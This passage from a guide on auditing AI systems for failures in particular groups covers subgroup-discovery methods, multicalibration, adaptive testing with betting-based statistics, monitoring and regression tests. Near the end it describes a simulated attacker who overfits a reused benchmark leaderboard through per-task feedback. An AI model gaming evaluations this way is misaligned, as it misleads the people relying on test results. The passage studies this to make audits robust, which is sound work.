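The Home Office had a different algorithm tested for a planned national matching service. Biometric Update reports that this algorithm, from the company Idemia, found the right person every time and made no false matches for any group at thresholds between 3052 and 3981. The two companies use different scales, so a threshold of 0.8 on the old algorithm has no direct equivalent on the new one. A rate of zero is also hard to interpret without the sample size. If a group's result came from 1,000 searches, the 95% confidence interval would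 extend to about 0.4%, ten times the old algorithm's rate for white people. The false positive rate could also rise if the gallery in service is larger than the one in the test.

Police also use live face recognition, which the National Physical Laboratory has tested separately. Its *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* used the same dataset and method as its 2023 test of another live system. This makes the two algorithms easier to compare, but a force would still need to test its chosen system with its own cameras, lighting and watchlist.

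### When a result carries over

A pass should carry over to a new use only if all of these stay the same:

- the model, its version and its settings, including the threshold
- the task, including the size and make-up of any gallery
- the people, including how they come to be in front of the system
- the conditions, such as equipment, noise, lighting and language
- the harm that an error causes, and who checks the output before anyone acts on it.

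If only the harm from errors changes, the old error rates still hold, and the tester can compare them with a new pass mark if the old test measured the right kind of error. If only the human checks change, the system's own error rates still hold, but the tester has to repeat any test that included the reviewers. If anything else on the list changes, the tester should rerun the test for every group that has a pass mark, even if the new use looks similar to the old one, unless someone can explain why the change wouldn't affect any group's error rate.

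For the systems discussed so far, the rule gives these answers:

| Change | Decision |
|---|---|
| The speech-to-text tool goes to a seventh clinic with the same microphones and similar patients and consultations | Carry the result over, with a spot check |
| The clinics start using the tool for telephone consultations | Rerun, because the sound is different |
| A court starts using the tool | Rerun with a new measure, since exact wording now matters |
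| A door that checked badges starts identifying people from their faces alone | Rerun, because a one-to-one check has become a search |
| A hiring vendor trains a model for another job | Rerun for that job |
| The police lower the match threshold | Rerun at the new threshold |

A spot check can reveal a problem, but it misses too many to replace a full test. Suppose the tool's error rate for patients with interpreters was 6% at the first six clinics, and a seventh clinic checks 50 notes from its own patients with interpreters. If the rate there is also 6%, the check would find eight or more faulty notes only about 1% of the time, so finding eight is a good reason to stop and investigate. But if the rate there is 15%, the check would find eight or more only about half the time.

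A failure in one use should carry over to another more readily than a pass. If the tool fails for patients with interpreters in a quiet consulting room, a court should assume that it will also fail for witnesses with interpreters until a test in court shows otherwise. That assumption may inconvenience the court, but wrongly relying on a pass from the consulting room could deny a witness a fair hearing.

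A vendor with 1,746 positions can't collect hundreds of new cases from each group for every position. It can pool positions that share a model, a threshold and a similar set of applicants, as long as it chooses which positions to pool before seeing the results and also reports each position separately. It should begin with the positions that attract the most applicants. In the pymetrics data, fewer than a quarter of the positions with adverse impact on Black applicants accounted for 80% of the affected applications. Positions with too few cases to judge should stay marked "inconclusive", and the employer should have a person review the applications that the tool would reject.

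## Searching for failing groups that nobody named

A tester can run every planned test and still miss a failing group, because the plan covers only the groups that somebody thought of. A program can search the results for other failing groups. The search is exploratory, so its findings are tentative until the tester checks them on new cases.

### Why a list made in advance is not enough

A system can look fair on each trait and be very unfair to people with particular combinations of them. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population split evenly by race and by sex, and a system that gives a positive result only to Black men and white women. These are the shares of each group that get one:

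| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A test by race or by sex can show no difference even when no Black woman or white man ever gets a positive result. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations of fairness when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that a later study found such violations even in systems that training had made fair on each trait separately.

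Listing the four combinations would catch this failure, but not one that depends on a trait the data doesn't label. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes such a failure in a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a tube called a chest drain, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already had one. The model's AUC (the probability that it scores a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it) was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The model had apparently learned to treat the drain as a sign of the disease, so it did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

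Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain distinct kinds of case that no label separates. A radiologist noticed the drains by looking through the model's errors. In another dataset, a radiologist labeled hip fractures by type, which showed that the model had found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Both methods take a lot of an expert's time, and an expert can easily overlook a rare group that accounts for only a few errors.

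A list limited to demographic groups can also lead testers to check the wrong groups. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examines models that predict the course of Alzheimer's disease as a range, which should contain the true result for a stated share of patients. The actual share fell short of the stated one by an average of 6.1 percentage points for groups at high clinical risk, while the average shortfall was zero for groups defined by sex, age, education or race.

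### Combining recorded traits

If the data record many traits, a program can test combinations of them. Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) describe in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, does this in five steps:

1. Sort continuous traits, such as age, into bands.
2. For each group defined by one trait, compare the model's average error with its average error for everyone else.
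3. Convert the difference into an effect size, and keep the groups above a chosen minimum.
4. Test those groups for statistical significance, largest first, and report the ones that pass.
5. Add another trait to the groups it hasn't reported, and repeat until it has found as many failing groups as the tester asked for.

The effect size compares the difference with how much errors vary from person to person:

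effect size = √2 × (error in group − error elsewhere) / √(variance in group + variance elsewhere)

Chung and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts whether an American earns over $50,000. The effect size was 0.28 for men and 0.33 for people with doctorates. With a minimum effect size of 0.3, Slice Finder would report people with doctorates if the difference was significant. It wouldn't report men, but would then test narrower groups such as men with a master's degree.

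This search would find the failure in Kearns and colleagues' example, because it keeps adding traits to groups that look fine. But it stops adding traits to a group once it reports that group. If it reports all men, it won't find that the model is far worse for older men, so the tester should rerun the search within each reported group. The number of combinations is also a problem. Kearns and colleagues prove that no program can reliably find the worst-treated group quickly in every dataset, though ordinary learning methods often find it in practice.

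### Growing a tree

A tree search tests fewer combinations of traits than an exhaustive search. It splits people into the two groups between which the model's error differs most, then splits each group the same way. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) uses this method to find groups for whom a medical model overestimates or underestimates risk.

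For each trait, their program sorts the patients by that trait and compares two running totals, the share of predicted deaths and the share of actual deaths. Suppose a model predicts 100 deaths among 1,000 patients, and 100 die. If patients aged 65 or under account for 45 of the predicted deaths and 30 of the actual ones, the gap at 65 is 15 points. The largest gap at any age is the score for age. The program then shuffles the predictions and outcomes among the patients 500 times to estimate how large a gap chance would produce. It picks the trait with the strongest evidence of a gap, splits the patients at the value that separates them best, and repeats the process within each part. It stops when no trait passes a corrected significance test, or after five levels.

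In simulations with 1,000 patients and no real differences, the program made a split 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The program identified the traits behind the model's errors about 92% of the time when the errors were large, but only 6% of the time when they were small. A tree with no splits is therefore weak evidence that a model works for everyone.

Neher and Wolfson then used data from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments that enrolled patients in 15 countries from 1990 to 1993. They took 30,510 patients who had received one of two drugs. They used 20% of these patients to train six models that predict death within 30 days, 60% to grow the trees and 20% to check the results. Because a better drug can prevent a death that a model rightly predicted, they compared the predictions with estimates of how many patients would have died on the older drug.

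The six models had similar overall results, with AUCs of about 0.78 to 0.82, but the trees found large groups for whom the predictions were inaccurate. One of the more detailed models predicted too few deaths for 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited longer for treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. It predicted too many for 5,993 US patients with less severe heart failure and no damage in certain parts of the heart. Most of the groups involved three or more traits, so few testers would have listed them. Many of the patterns also appeared in the patients held back for checking, especially when Neher and Wolfson ignored groups of fewer than 50. But those patients came from the same trial, so the check doesn't show that the patterns would hold in a hospital today.

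The tree picks one trait at a time, so it can miss a failure that appears only in a combination of traits. In the example of Kearns and colleagues, it would find no difference by race or sex and stop. Neher and Wolfson's simulations couldn't reveal this weakness because every failure they simulated also showed up in at least one trait alone. A tester who uses a tree should therefore test every pair of traits separately.

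### Clustering images and texts

Neither kind of search can find chest drains if nobody has recorded them. For images, sound and text, a program can instead group cases that a neural network represents similarly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) does this in three steps.

First, a network trained on pairs of images and captions turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content. The same network can turn phrases into embeddings that are comparable with those of the images. Domino then sorts the images into clusters whose members have similar embeddings, the same correct answer and the same prediction from the model under test. It does so by maximising

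Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(cluster j) × P(embedding i | j) × [P(answer i | j) × P(prediction i | j)]^γ

where i runs over the images and j over the clusters. A larger γ gives more weight to the kind of error and less to how alike the images are. Finally, Domino describes each cluster in words. It averages the cluster's embeddings, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding matches the remainder best. For a bird detector that sees birds in empty skies, the phrase might be "sky".

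Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 tasks that each had a known failing group. It found the group in 36% of them, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. On ordinary photographs, the phrase it ranked first to describe the group was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure. Their warning that such a tool can give developers a false sense of security is justified, since Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the known groups.

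*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* reports a test of a simplified Domino on a model that looks for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The dataset had 223,228 images. The researchers formed 15 clusters on one part of it and measured the model's performance on another part, with 22,281 images, so they didn't judge the clusters on the images that had produced them. They compared the clusters with 17 groups based on recorded traits such as age, sex, race and the angle of the X-ray:

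| | Recorded groups | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
| Share of enlarged hearts found | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| AUC | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Groups whose accuracy differed significantly from the rest | 8 of 17 | 11 of 15 |

Part of this contrast comes from the clustering method, which uses the model's own predictions and so tends to group flagged cases together. If a tester put every flagged X-ray in one group, the model would have found 100% of that group's enlarged hearts and cleared none of its healthy patients, even if the people in it had nothing else in common. The worst cluster is close to this, since the model flagged nearly everyone in it. The AUC depends less directly on which cases the model flagged, and it still varied more between the clusters than between the recorded groups.

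The researchers then compared each cluster with the recorded traits. The angle of the X-ray and the presence of medical devices explained the clusters better than demographic traits did. In one cluster, associated with heavier men, the model detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts. Another contained many patients with pacemakers. After the researchers retrained the model to do better on that cluster, they tested it on images with pacemakers. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on diseased and healthy patients) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, but only 200 test images had labels for pacemakers, so the gain could be due to chance.

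The failures that clustering can find depend on the network that makes the embeddings. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that networks learn to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences between scanners, so clusters based on their embeddings may miss failures that these differences cause. Using a different network from the one under test helps. On ordinary photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues got much better clusters from other networks' embeddings than from those of the model they were testing. In the X-ray study, clusters from a network trained on medical data were associated with lung disease, while those from a general-purpose network were not, so it makes sense to try at least two networks.

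### The worst of 1,000 random groups

A tester who checks enough groups will find one for which the system seems to fail. Suppose a system has the same 10% chance of being wrong about every patient, and a tester sorts 50,000 patients by the last three digits of their record numbers. That makes 1,000 groups of 50, with five errors each on average. The worst group will typically have about 13 errors, a rate of 26%. Its 95% confidence interval, 16% to 40%, excludes the true rate.

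If the tester had chosen that group in advance, the probability of 13 or more errors would have been about 1 in 1,000. With 1,000 groups to choose from, such a result is unsurprising. It would look much more convincing if the group were "widowed men over 70 with diabetes" rather than "patients whose numbers end in 417", because people can usually think of a reason why a system would fail such men.

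Correcting for multiple comparisons helps, but the clearest check is to test the group on fresh data. The tester writes down the group's definition and a rule, such as "confirm the failure if the system is wrong about at least 30 of the next 200 patients in this group". For 200 patients whose numbers end in 417, the system would be expected to make 20 errors, and it would make 30 or more by chance only about 2% of the time. If the system's true error rate for a group were 20%, the tester would confirm the failure about 97% of the time.

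Testers who can't collect new cases often search one half of their data for failing groups and check the results on the other half. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) did this in *Measurement Under Selection*, using 160 questions that required Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, to look up codes in linked tables. The model did much worse on questions that needed a long chain of lookups. The difference in error rates was 67 percentage points in the half they searched and 48 in the other half, so it was real, but the search had probably exaggerated it.

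Repantis and colleagues also used 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks. A search program found groups of questions with high error rates, but their test confirmed none of the patterns they had chosen to check. This is weak evidence that the model has no such weaknesses, because in simulations with samples of these sizes, their method confirmed a real 10-point difference less than 4% of the time. A difference had to be about 36 points or more for the method to confirm it 80% of the time. A small dataset is therefore better for suggesting groups than for ruling them out, and the tester should spend any budget for new cases on the suspected groups.

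### Whether people can use what a search finds

Someone also has to describe what the cases in a cluster have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to do this for a model that detects objects in photographs. Each student saw 12 sets of up to 20 images. Some sets came from Domino, some came from a similar program called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. For each set, the student described a kind of image on which the model seemed to do badly.

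The researchers then looked for other images that fit each description and found enough for 136 of the 180. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its accuracy on that type of object. Of the descriptions based on Domino, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random errors was statistically significant.

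Descriptions that fitted a set well were no more likely to be correct. Students' descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all the sets from the two programs. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the programs pick out the images in a group that the model got wrong. If a program shows 20 photographs of giraffes behind fences and the model missed most of the giraffes, a student is likely to blame the fences, even if the model found the giraffe in hundreds of similar photographs that the program left out.

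The students also often disagreed with each other. Three of them looked at each set, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the sets from the two programs. They were looking at everyday objects, so radiologists looking at X-rays might do better or worse. A tester should have several people describe each cluster independently, then collect new cases that fit each description. New cases that a program assigns to the same cluster can confirm that the system fails on that cluster, but not that anyone has described it correctly.

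### Multicalibration

Developers can also try to prevent such failures when they build a model that predicts probabilities. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 70% of the borrowers it gives a 70% chance of repaying do repay. A lender's model can be calibrated for a group and still lead the lender to treat some members badly. Suppose half the group's members have a 90% chance of repaying and the other half have a 50% chance. A model that gives everyone 70% is calibrated for the group, but the more reliable half may miss out on loans they should have got.

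Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, requires calibration for every group in a large collection at once. For each group S and each predicted probability v,

|average true probability among members of S who were given v − v| ≤ α

where α is the largest error allowed, with an exception for predictions that very few members receive. The groups can overlap and needn't involve a sensitive trait. The collection might contain every group that a rule with up to four recorded traits can pick out. If one of those rules picks out the more reliable borrowers, the model can no longer give them 70%. To build such a model, a program looks for a group and a predicted value that are off, moves those predictions towards the observed rate, and repeats. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this costs almost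 nothing in overall accuracy.

It does cost data. If every group makes up at least a share γ of the population, their method needs a number of cases proportional to at most

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

Going from 1,000 groups to a million only doubles this figure, but halving the allowed error multiplies it by about 45. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settled how much data the best possible method needs, using a different measure of error. The number of cases needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε³, so halving the error takes about eight times the data. For ordinary calibration, the number grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times the data. However, the paper's measure weights each group's error by the group's share of the population. If a model is off by 50 percentage points for a group making up 1% of the population, its error for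 that group is only 0.005, so small groups still need separate tests even when the overall figure is good.

The guarantee also covers only groups in the collection, and only how well predictions match recorded outcomes. If doctors missed the disease in many of a group's members, a multicalibrated model will learn to miss it too.

### Groups that match no social category

Some failing groups, such as patients without chest drains, are not what people would normally call groups. In the X-ray study, some clusters matched none of the recorded traits closely enough to explain them. Whether an unfairness test should count such groups is debatable. Kearns and colleagues point out that a critic could accuse any imperfect system of being unfair to the set of people it got wrong. Only making the system perfect would eliminate that set.

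A useful test is whether someone could have identified the group's members before knowing that the system was wrong about them, and whether the failure appears again in new cases. The patients without drains pass both parts. A cluster that nobody can describe might also pass, since a program can assign the next patient to it. The X-ray researchers suggest sending such patients to a specialist and having experts study the images for a shared feature. The referral protects patients even if the experts never find one.

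Social groups still deserve separate attention, because a failure can compound an existing injustice and the law often protects these groups specifically. An unnamed cluster may also contain many members of such a group, as when Pacific Islanders were over-represented in the cluster with many pacemakers. The tester should check who is in each confirmed cluster before treating the failure as purely technical. But a missed collapsed lung is just as dangerous to a patient who belongs to no recognised group, so the severity of harm should decide how quickly somebody acts.

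## Adding tests as results come in

Checking whether a system fails for a suspected group takes new cases, and an expert may have to mark each one. Many testers therefore use adaptive testing, in which they choose the next cases, and when to stop, based on earlier results. They try a few cases, see a failure, write more cases like it, and stop when they are satisfied. This finds failures quickly, but ordinary statistics can't measure how strong the resulting evidence is.

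### From CheckList to AdaTest

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a grid for testing language software. Its rows are abilities, such as understanding negation or treating groups fairly. Its columns are types of test: simple cases with a known answer, changes to the input that should not affect the output, and changes that should shift the output in a known direction. Testers fill templates with lists of words to produce many cases at once. When the researchers swapped place names in tweets to airlines, such as Canada for Cuba, Google's sentiment tool failed 20.8% of the tests. In a user study, people with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

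CheckList users still had to think of the failures themselves. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, in which a language model writes new tests that resemble existing ones. The program runs them on the system, and the tester reviews those that failed or nearly failed and keeps the valid ones as a basis for the next round. AdaTest soon revealed that Microsoft's sentiment tool labelled "I am a racial minority" as negative, although the CheckList tests it started from had found no such failures. Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList.

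*Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) quotes the stopping rule from one AdaTest experiment: "until finding failures becomes qualitatively difficult". Difficulty finding failures could mean that few remain, or that the tester has run out of ideas.

### Why ordinary statistics break down

An ordinary p-value assumes that the tester fixed the number of cases in advance. Suppose a system has the same error rate for two groups, and a tester recalculates the p-value after each of ten equal batches, using all the results so far. The chance that at least one of the ten p-values falls below 0.05 is about 19%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who keeps adding cases and recalculating the p-value indefinitely is certain to get a significant result eventually.

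Cases picked for difficulty can't show average performance either. Suppose a system is wrong on 2% of easy cases, which make up 95% of the total, and on 40% of hard ones. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%. A tester who looks for failures might collect 30 hard cases and 10 easy ones, and would expect about 12 errors in 40, or 30%. That figure depends mostly on how well the tester finds hard cases.

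### Two hypotheses about one audit

Zhou and colleagues get round this by testing two claims that don't involve an average:

- The no-failure hypothesis is that the system meets the threshold for every group above a minimum size, such as 5% of cases.
- The discovery hypothesis is that this tester's way of choosing cases will lead to a group below the threshold within a set budget of m cases.

If the tester rejects the no-failure hypothesis, the system is failing on some group, which can be any set of cases. Rejecting the discovery hypothesis means that the system has passed this particular audit, and if the tester can't reject either hypothesis, the audit is inconclusive.

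The tester measures the evidence against each hypothesis with an e-process, which is the running total from betting against that hypothesis. The total starts at 1 and never goes below zero. If the hypothesis is true, the total's expected value is at most 1 whenever the tester decides to stop. The tester rejects the hypothesis when the total reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. For a risk of 5%, the threshold is 20. Because of the limit on the expected value, a true hypothesis has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching that threshold, so the tester can check the total after every case and stop at any point.

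### Working a bet by hand

The simplest e-process compares two accuracies, the threshold q and a lower figure that the tester suspects, q − δ. After each case, the tester multiplies the total by

(probability of the result if accuracy is q − δ) / (probability of the result if accuracy is q).

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the tester suspects 0.7. Each success multiplies the stake by 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78, and each failure multiplies it by 0.3 / 0.1 = 3. Here is how the stake might change over nine cases:

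| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Stake | 0.78 | 2.33 | 1.81 | 1.41 | 4.23 | 3.29 | 9.88 | 7.68 | 23.05 |

Four failures in nine cases raise the stake above 20, so the tester can stop and report a failing group. If the true accuracy were exactly 0.9, the bet would be fair, because 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 ≈ 1. If the accuracy were higher, the stake would tend to shrink.

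The bet lets the tester stop early, but it gives weaker evidence than a test with a fixed number of cases. If the tester had planned exactly nine cases, an ordinary test would give a p-value of 0.008. The bet gives the equivalent of roughly 1/23, or 0.043.

The suspected accuracy also matters. With these multipliers, the stake tends to grow only if the true accuracy is below about 81%, so the tester would probably miss a group at 85%. Zhou and colleagues therefore also try re-estimating the suspected accuracy from the earlier cases. They also try dividing the stake among many possible starting points, because a tester may need a while to find the failing group. Combining the two methods worked best in their experiments.

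The guarantee holds only if the tester chooses the group before seeing the result and then draws a case from it at random. The tester can switch groups after any case and keep the same stake. Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026), in *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, prove that choosing the next source of data from past results doesn't raise the risk of a false alarm. But a stake built up across several groups can show only that the system is failing at least one of them. To show that it is failing a particular group, the tester needs a separate stake for each group and a higher limit. With 20 groups, a limit of 400 keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

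If the tester writes the cases instead of drawing them from real ones, a failure may come from a group smaller than the minimum size. The report should then say how the tester produced the cases.

### Why a pass takes longer and proves less

A pass requires a second bet, which starts only at case m, the last case in the tester's budget. With a threshold of 0.9 and a suspected accuracy of 0.97, each success multiplies the stake in this bet by 1.08 and each failure multiplies it by 0.3. The stake reaches 20 after 40 successes in a row, and each failure adds about 16 to the number of successes needed. If m is 40, no system can pass in fewer than 79 cases.

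The tester can't declare a pass before case m because the discovery hypothesis allows the tester until then to find the failing group. Two audits can have the same choices and results for the first 30 cases, even if the tester then turns to a failing group in one and never does in the other. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a method has at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a pass, it also has at most a 5% chance of rightly declaring one before case m.

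Even then, how much a pass shows depends on which cases the tester chose. If the speech-to-text tool is tested only on patients who speak directly to the doctor, it can pass while failing every patient with an interpreter. A pass would rule out a failing group only if the tester's strategy were certain to find one eventually and the budget could grow without limit. No real audit has an unlimited budget, so any report of a pass should describe how the tester searched and what the budget was.

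### Two experiments

Zhou and colleagues first tried the method on 448 difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They simulated a model's results so that they knew where it failed. In three versions the failures were in chemistry, with accuracies from 25% to 77% against a threshold of 85%. The fourth version had no failing group. They ran 100 audits of each version, with up to 250 cases per audit.

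An automated tester that learned from each result found the failures much more often than testers with fixed sampling plans. A tester that knew in advance where to look needed only about 15 to 25 cases. Fixed plans, such as sampling equally from known groups, often passed a model that had a failing group. When there was no failing group, no method reported one.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. Experts had checked 81 notes for 28 categories of information, which makes 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% for identifying high-priority patients to 100% for the date of last drug use. Eleven categories fell below the 83% threshold. In 40 simulated audits with m set at 40, the adaptive tester concentrated on the weak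 categories, and the combined version of the bet detected failure most often among the adaptive methods.

These categories are kinds of information, not groups of patients. The automated tester was also given each category's definition, which probably made the weak ones easier to find. A group of patients whom the notes don't identify could be much harder to detect.

### Watching a known gap and measuring it cheaply

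If the groups are already known, a tester can bet directly on the difference between them. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) applies this to a stream of decisions. Suppose the tester compares one loan decision from each of two groups at a time, and bets half the stake that group A does better. If the lender approves A's applicant and rejects B's, the stake grows by half. The reverse result halves it, and two identical decisions leave it unchanged. If the approval rates are equal, the tester can't expect to gain. The actual method adjusts the size and direction of the bet as results arrive.

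On credit and census data, ordinary tests repeated without a correction produced far too many false alarms, while the betting method kept false alarms within its stated limit. The method also works when the model or the population changes, but it may miss a gap that opens briefly and then closes. Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many decisions.

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that estimates the gap between two groups' AUCs when the tester has to pay for every query. The program trains small stand-in models that reproduce the system's answers so far, one with the largest gap it can find and one with the smallest. It then queries the system on the cases where the two stand-ins disagree most, and repeats until their gaps are close together. The stand-ins score the whole pool of cases, so the estimate doesn't depend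 on the hard cases the program picked being typical.

The program needed 144 queries to estimate the gap within 0.02 for a toxic-comment detector with a planted bias, while sampling evenly by group needed 5,956. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which inferred people's occupations from short biographies, the two methods needed 340 and 1,748 queries. At a looser tolerance of 0.05, the advantage shrank to 148 against 212. The program doesn't reduce the labelling needed, because it starts with about 50,000 cases whose groups and correct answers are already known. The range it reported was also less reliable for GPT-4.1-mini than for the toxic-comment detector. Hartmann and colleagues warn against treating such a result as a certificate, since it covers one measure at one moment.

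### What should trigger a new test

A model update should always trigger a retest, even if it only fixes a known failure. Ribeiro and Lundberg retrained a sentiment model that had labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative. The retrained model then wrongly labelled negative statements, such as "I am against all deportations", as neutral. Vendors may also change a model without telling customers. A buyer can detect this by regularly running the same inputs and comparing the outputs. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) gives an e-process for deciding whether the behaviour has changed.

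New users are another reason to add tests, such as when a clinic opens in a new district or starts seeing patients who speak a different language. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares incoming text or images with a sample from before the change and keeps updating its estimate of how they differ. In the paper's tests, which included data from an AI scribe in use, a sample of 30 was enough to control false alarms. A shift in the data doesn't mean that the system is failing. The monitor may also miss a few new patients because they barely affect the total, so the clinic should count patients by group as well.

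Complaints can reveal failures that no monitor measures. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's share of reports with its share of users. Suppose patients with interpreters make up 5% of a clinic's patients but file 8.75% of the reports of faulty notes, which is 1.75 times their share of patients. They may be more likely to report problems. But if they file at most 1.25 times as many reports per faulty note as the average patient, their true rate of faulty notes is still at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The test can run after every report, with a correction for the number of groups.

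This calculation can't show that a system is free of failures, because patients who can't read the note or don't know how to complain may report few problems even when the tool often fails them. A group with few complaints still needs its scheduled tests.

### Checking notes every week

A simple bet is slow to detect failure in a system that starts well. With the multipliers from the worked example, 100 notes with six errors would reduce the stake to about 0.00000004. If the tool then broke down completely, the stake would reach 20 only after 19 failures in a row.

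The remedy is to add a new stake of 1 before each case:

new total = (old total + 1) × multiplier

The total can then recover quickly after a long run of good results. The alarm level also now sets the minimum average number of notes before a false alarm. With an alarm at 1,000, a tool that stays within its error limit will go at least 1,000 notes on average before a false alarm, which is nearly two years at ten notes a week. If the error rate jumped to 30%, the alarm would usually come after about 40 notes. A rise from 6% to 12% could go unnoticed for a long time, so weekly checks can't replace a full test.

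### Keeping old failures as regression tests

A regression test checks whether an update has brought back an old failure. For each failure, the tester should save the input, the correct output, the group affected and the version that failed, then run all the saved cases on every new version. *AdaT²* (2026) evaluates adaptive tests for conversational agents partly by how many deliberately planted faults they catch when used as regression tests.

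A new version can pass the old tests and still have similar failures. Ribeiro and Lundberg developed tests using Microsoft's sentiment tool, then ran them on Google's. Google's tool immediately failed tests on most topics. It passed the tests about immigration, but one round of new suggestions produced "I am an immigrant myself", which it labelled negative. Amazon's tool passed the enlarged set, but another round of suggestions turned up related failures. Every update should therefore get a new adaptive round as well as the old tests.

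Developers also need to see failures to fix them, but a model trained on a test case may learn only that case. It helps to write several variants of each failed case, give half to the developers and keep the rest for testing. A system's pass rate on regression tests doesn't estimate its accuracy, since every case was included because some version got it wrong.

### How reused test sets wear out

Even a hidden test set becomes less useful if developers keep using it. Some versions of a system score well by chance, and Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* that reusing the test set adds to this problem, because developers adapt later versions to earlier results.

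Their remedy is to tell the developer only whether a new version was accepted, and to demand stronger evidence as the rounds go on. They tested this by having a language model propose changes to a program that classifies forest cover, across 200 rounds. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods were not real improvements, compared with none for their method. Its final accuracy was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

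Reporting results by group may make a test set unreliable after fewer uses than reporting a single score. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) simulated an attacker who submits thousands of random combinations of two language models and uses the feedback to build a final entry that ranks first. When the attacker saw results for each task, the final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in an average of 95% of trials across four benchmarks. When the attacker saw the overall score only if it set a new record, this happened in 49% of trials. The benchmarks divided their results by task, but a report with results for ten groups gives a developer similar opportunities to exploit the feedback.

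Few developers behave like that attacker, and evidence from ordinary use is more reassuring. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes how researchers rebuilt two popular image test sets and found that accuracy dropped by 3% to 15% on one and 11% to 14% on the other. They attributed most of the drop to differences between the old and new images, and little to years of reuse. But those test sets were large and had one main score, and a set of 200 notes from patients with interpreters is much easier to fit by accident. Full results by group should still go to the buyer and the public, which is one more reason to use new cases for the next confirmatory test.

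### A schedule for the speech-to-text tool

The clinic's fixed plan set pass marks for three groups and gave no verdict for patients aged 65 or over with interpreters. A schedule for the same tool could look like this:

| When | What the clinic does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | Runs the planned test on 400 new recordings per group | Clinicians write the notes for any group without a pass |
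| Every week | Checks ten random notes from each group that passed and updates its running total | At 1,000, the clinic stops using the tool for that group and investigates |
| Every month | Compares each group's share of complaints with its share of patients, and looks for new languages or equipment | Over-representation by a factor of 1.5 or more leads to an adaptive round; a new use or group waits for its own planned test |
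| Before each update | Runs all regression tests, then an adaptive round with a budget of 40 cases, then the planned test on new recordings | The clinic keeps the old version if a serious failure returns or a group loses its pass |
| Once a year, even without an update | Repeats the planned test on new recordings | The same rules apply as before first use |

The adaptive rounds come first because they take less work than the planned test and may make it unnecessary. If 15 cases show that an update leaves allergies out of the notes for interpreted consultations, the clinic can reject the update without marking 1,200 notes.

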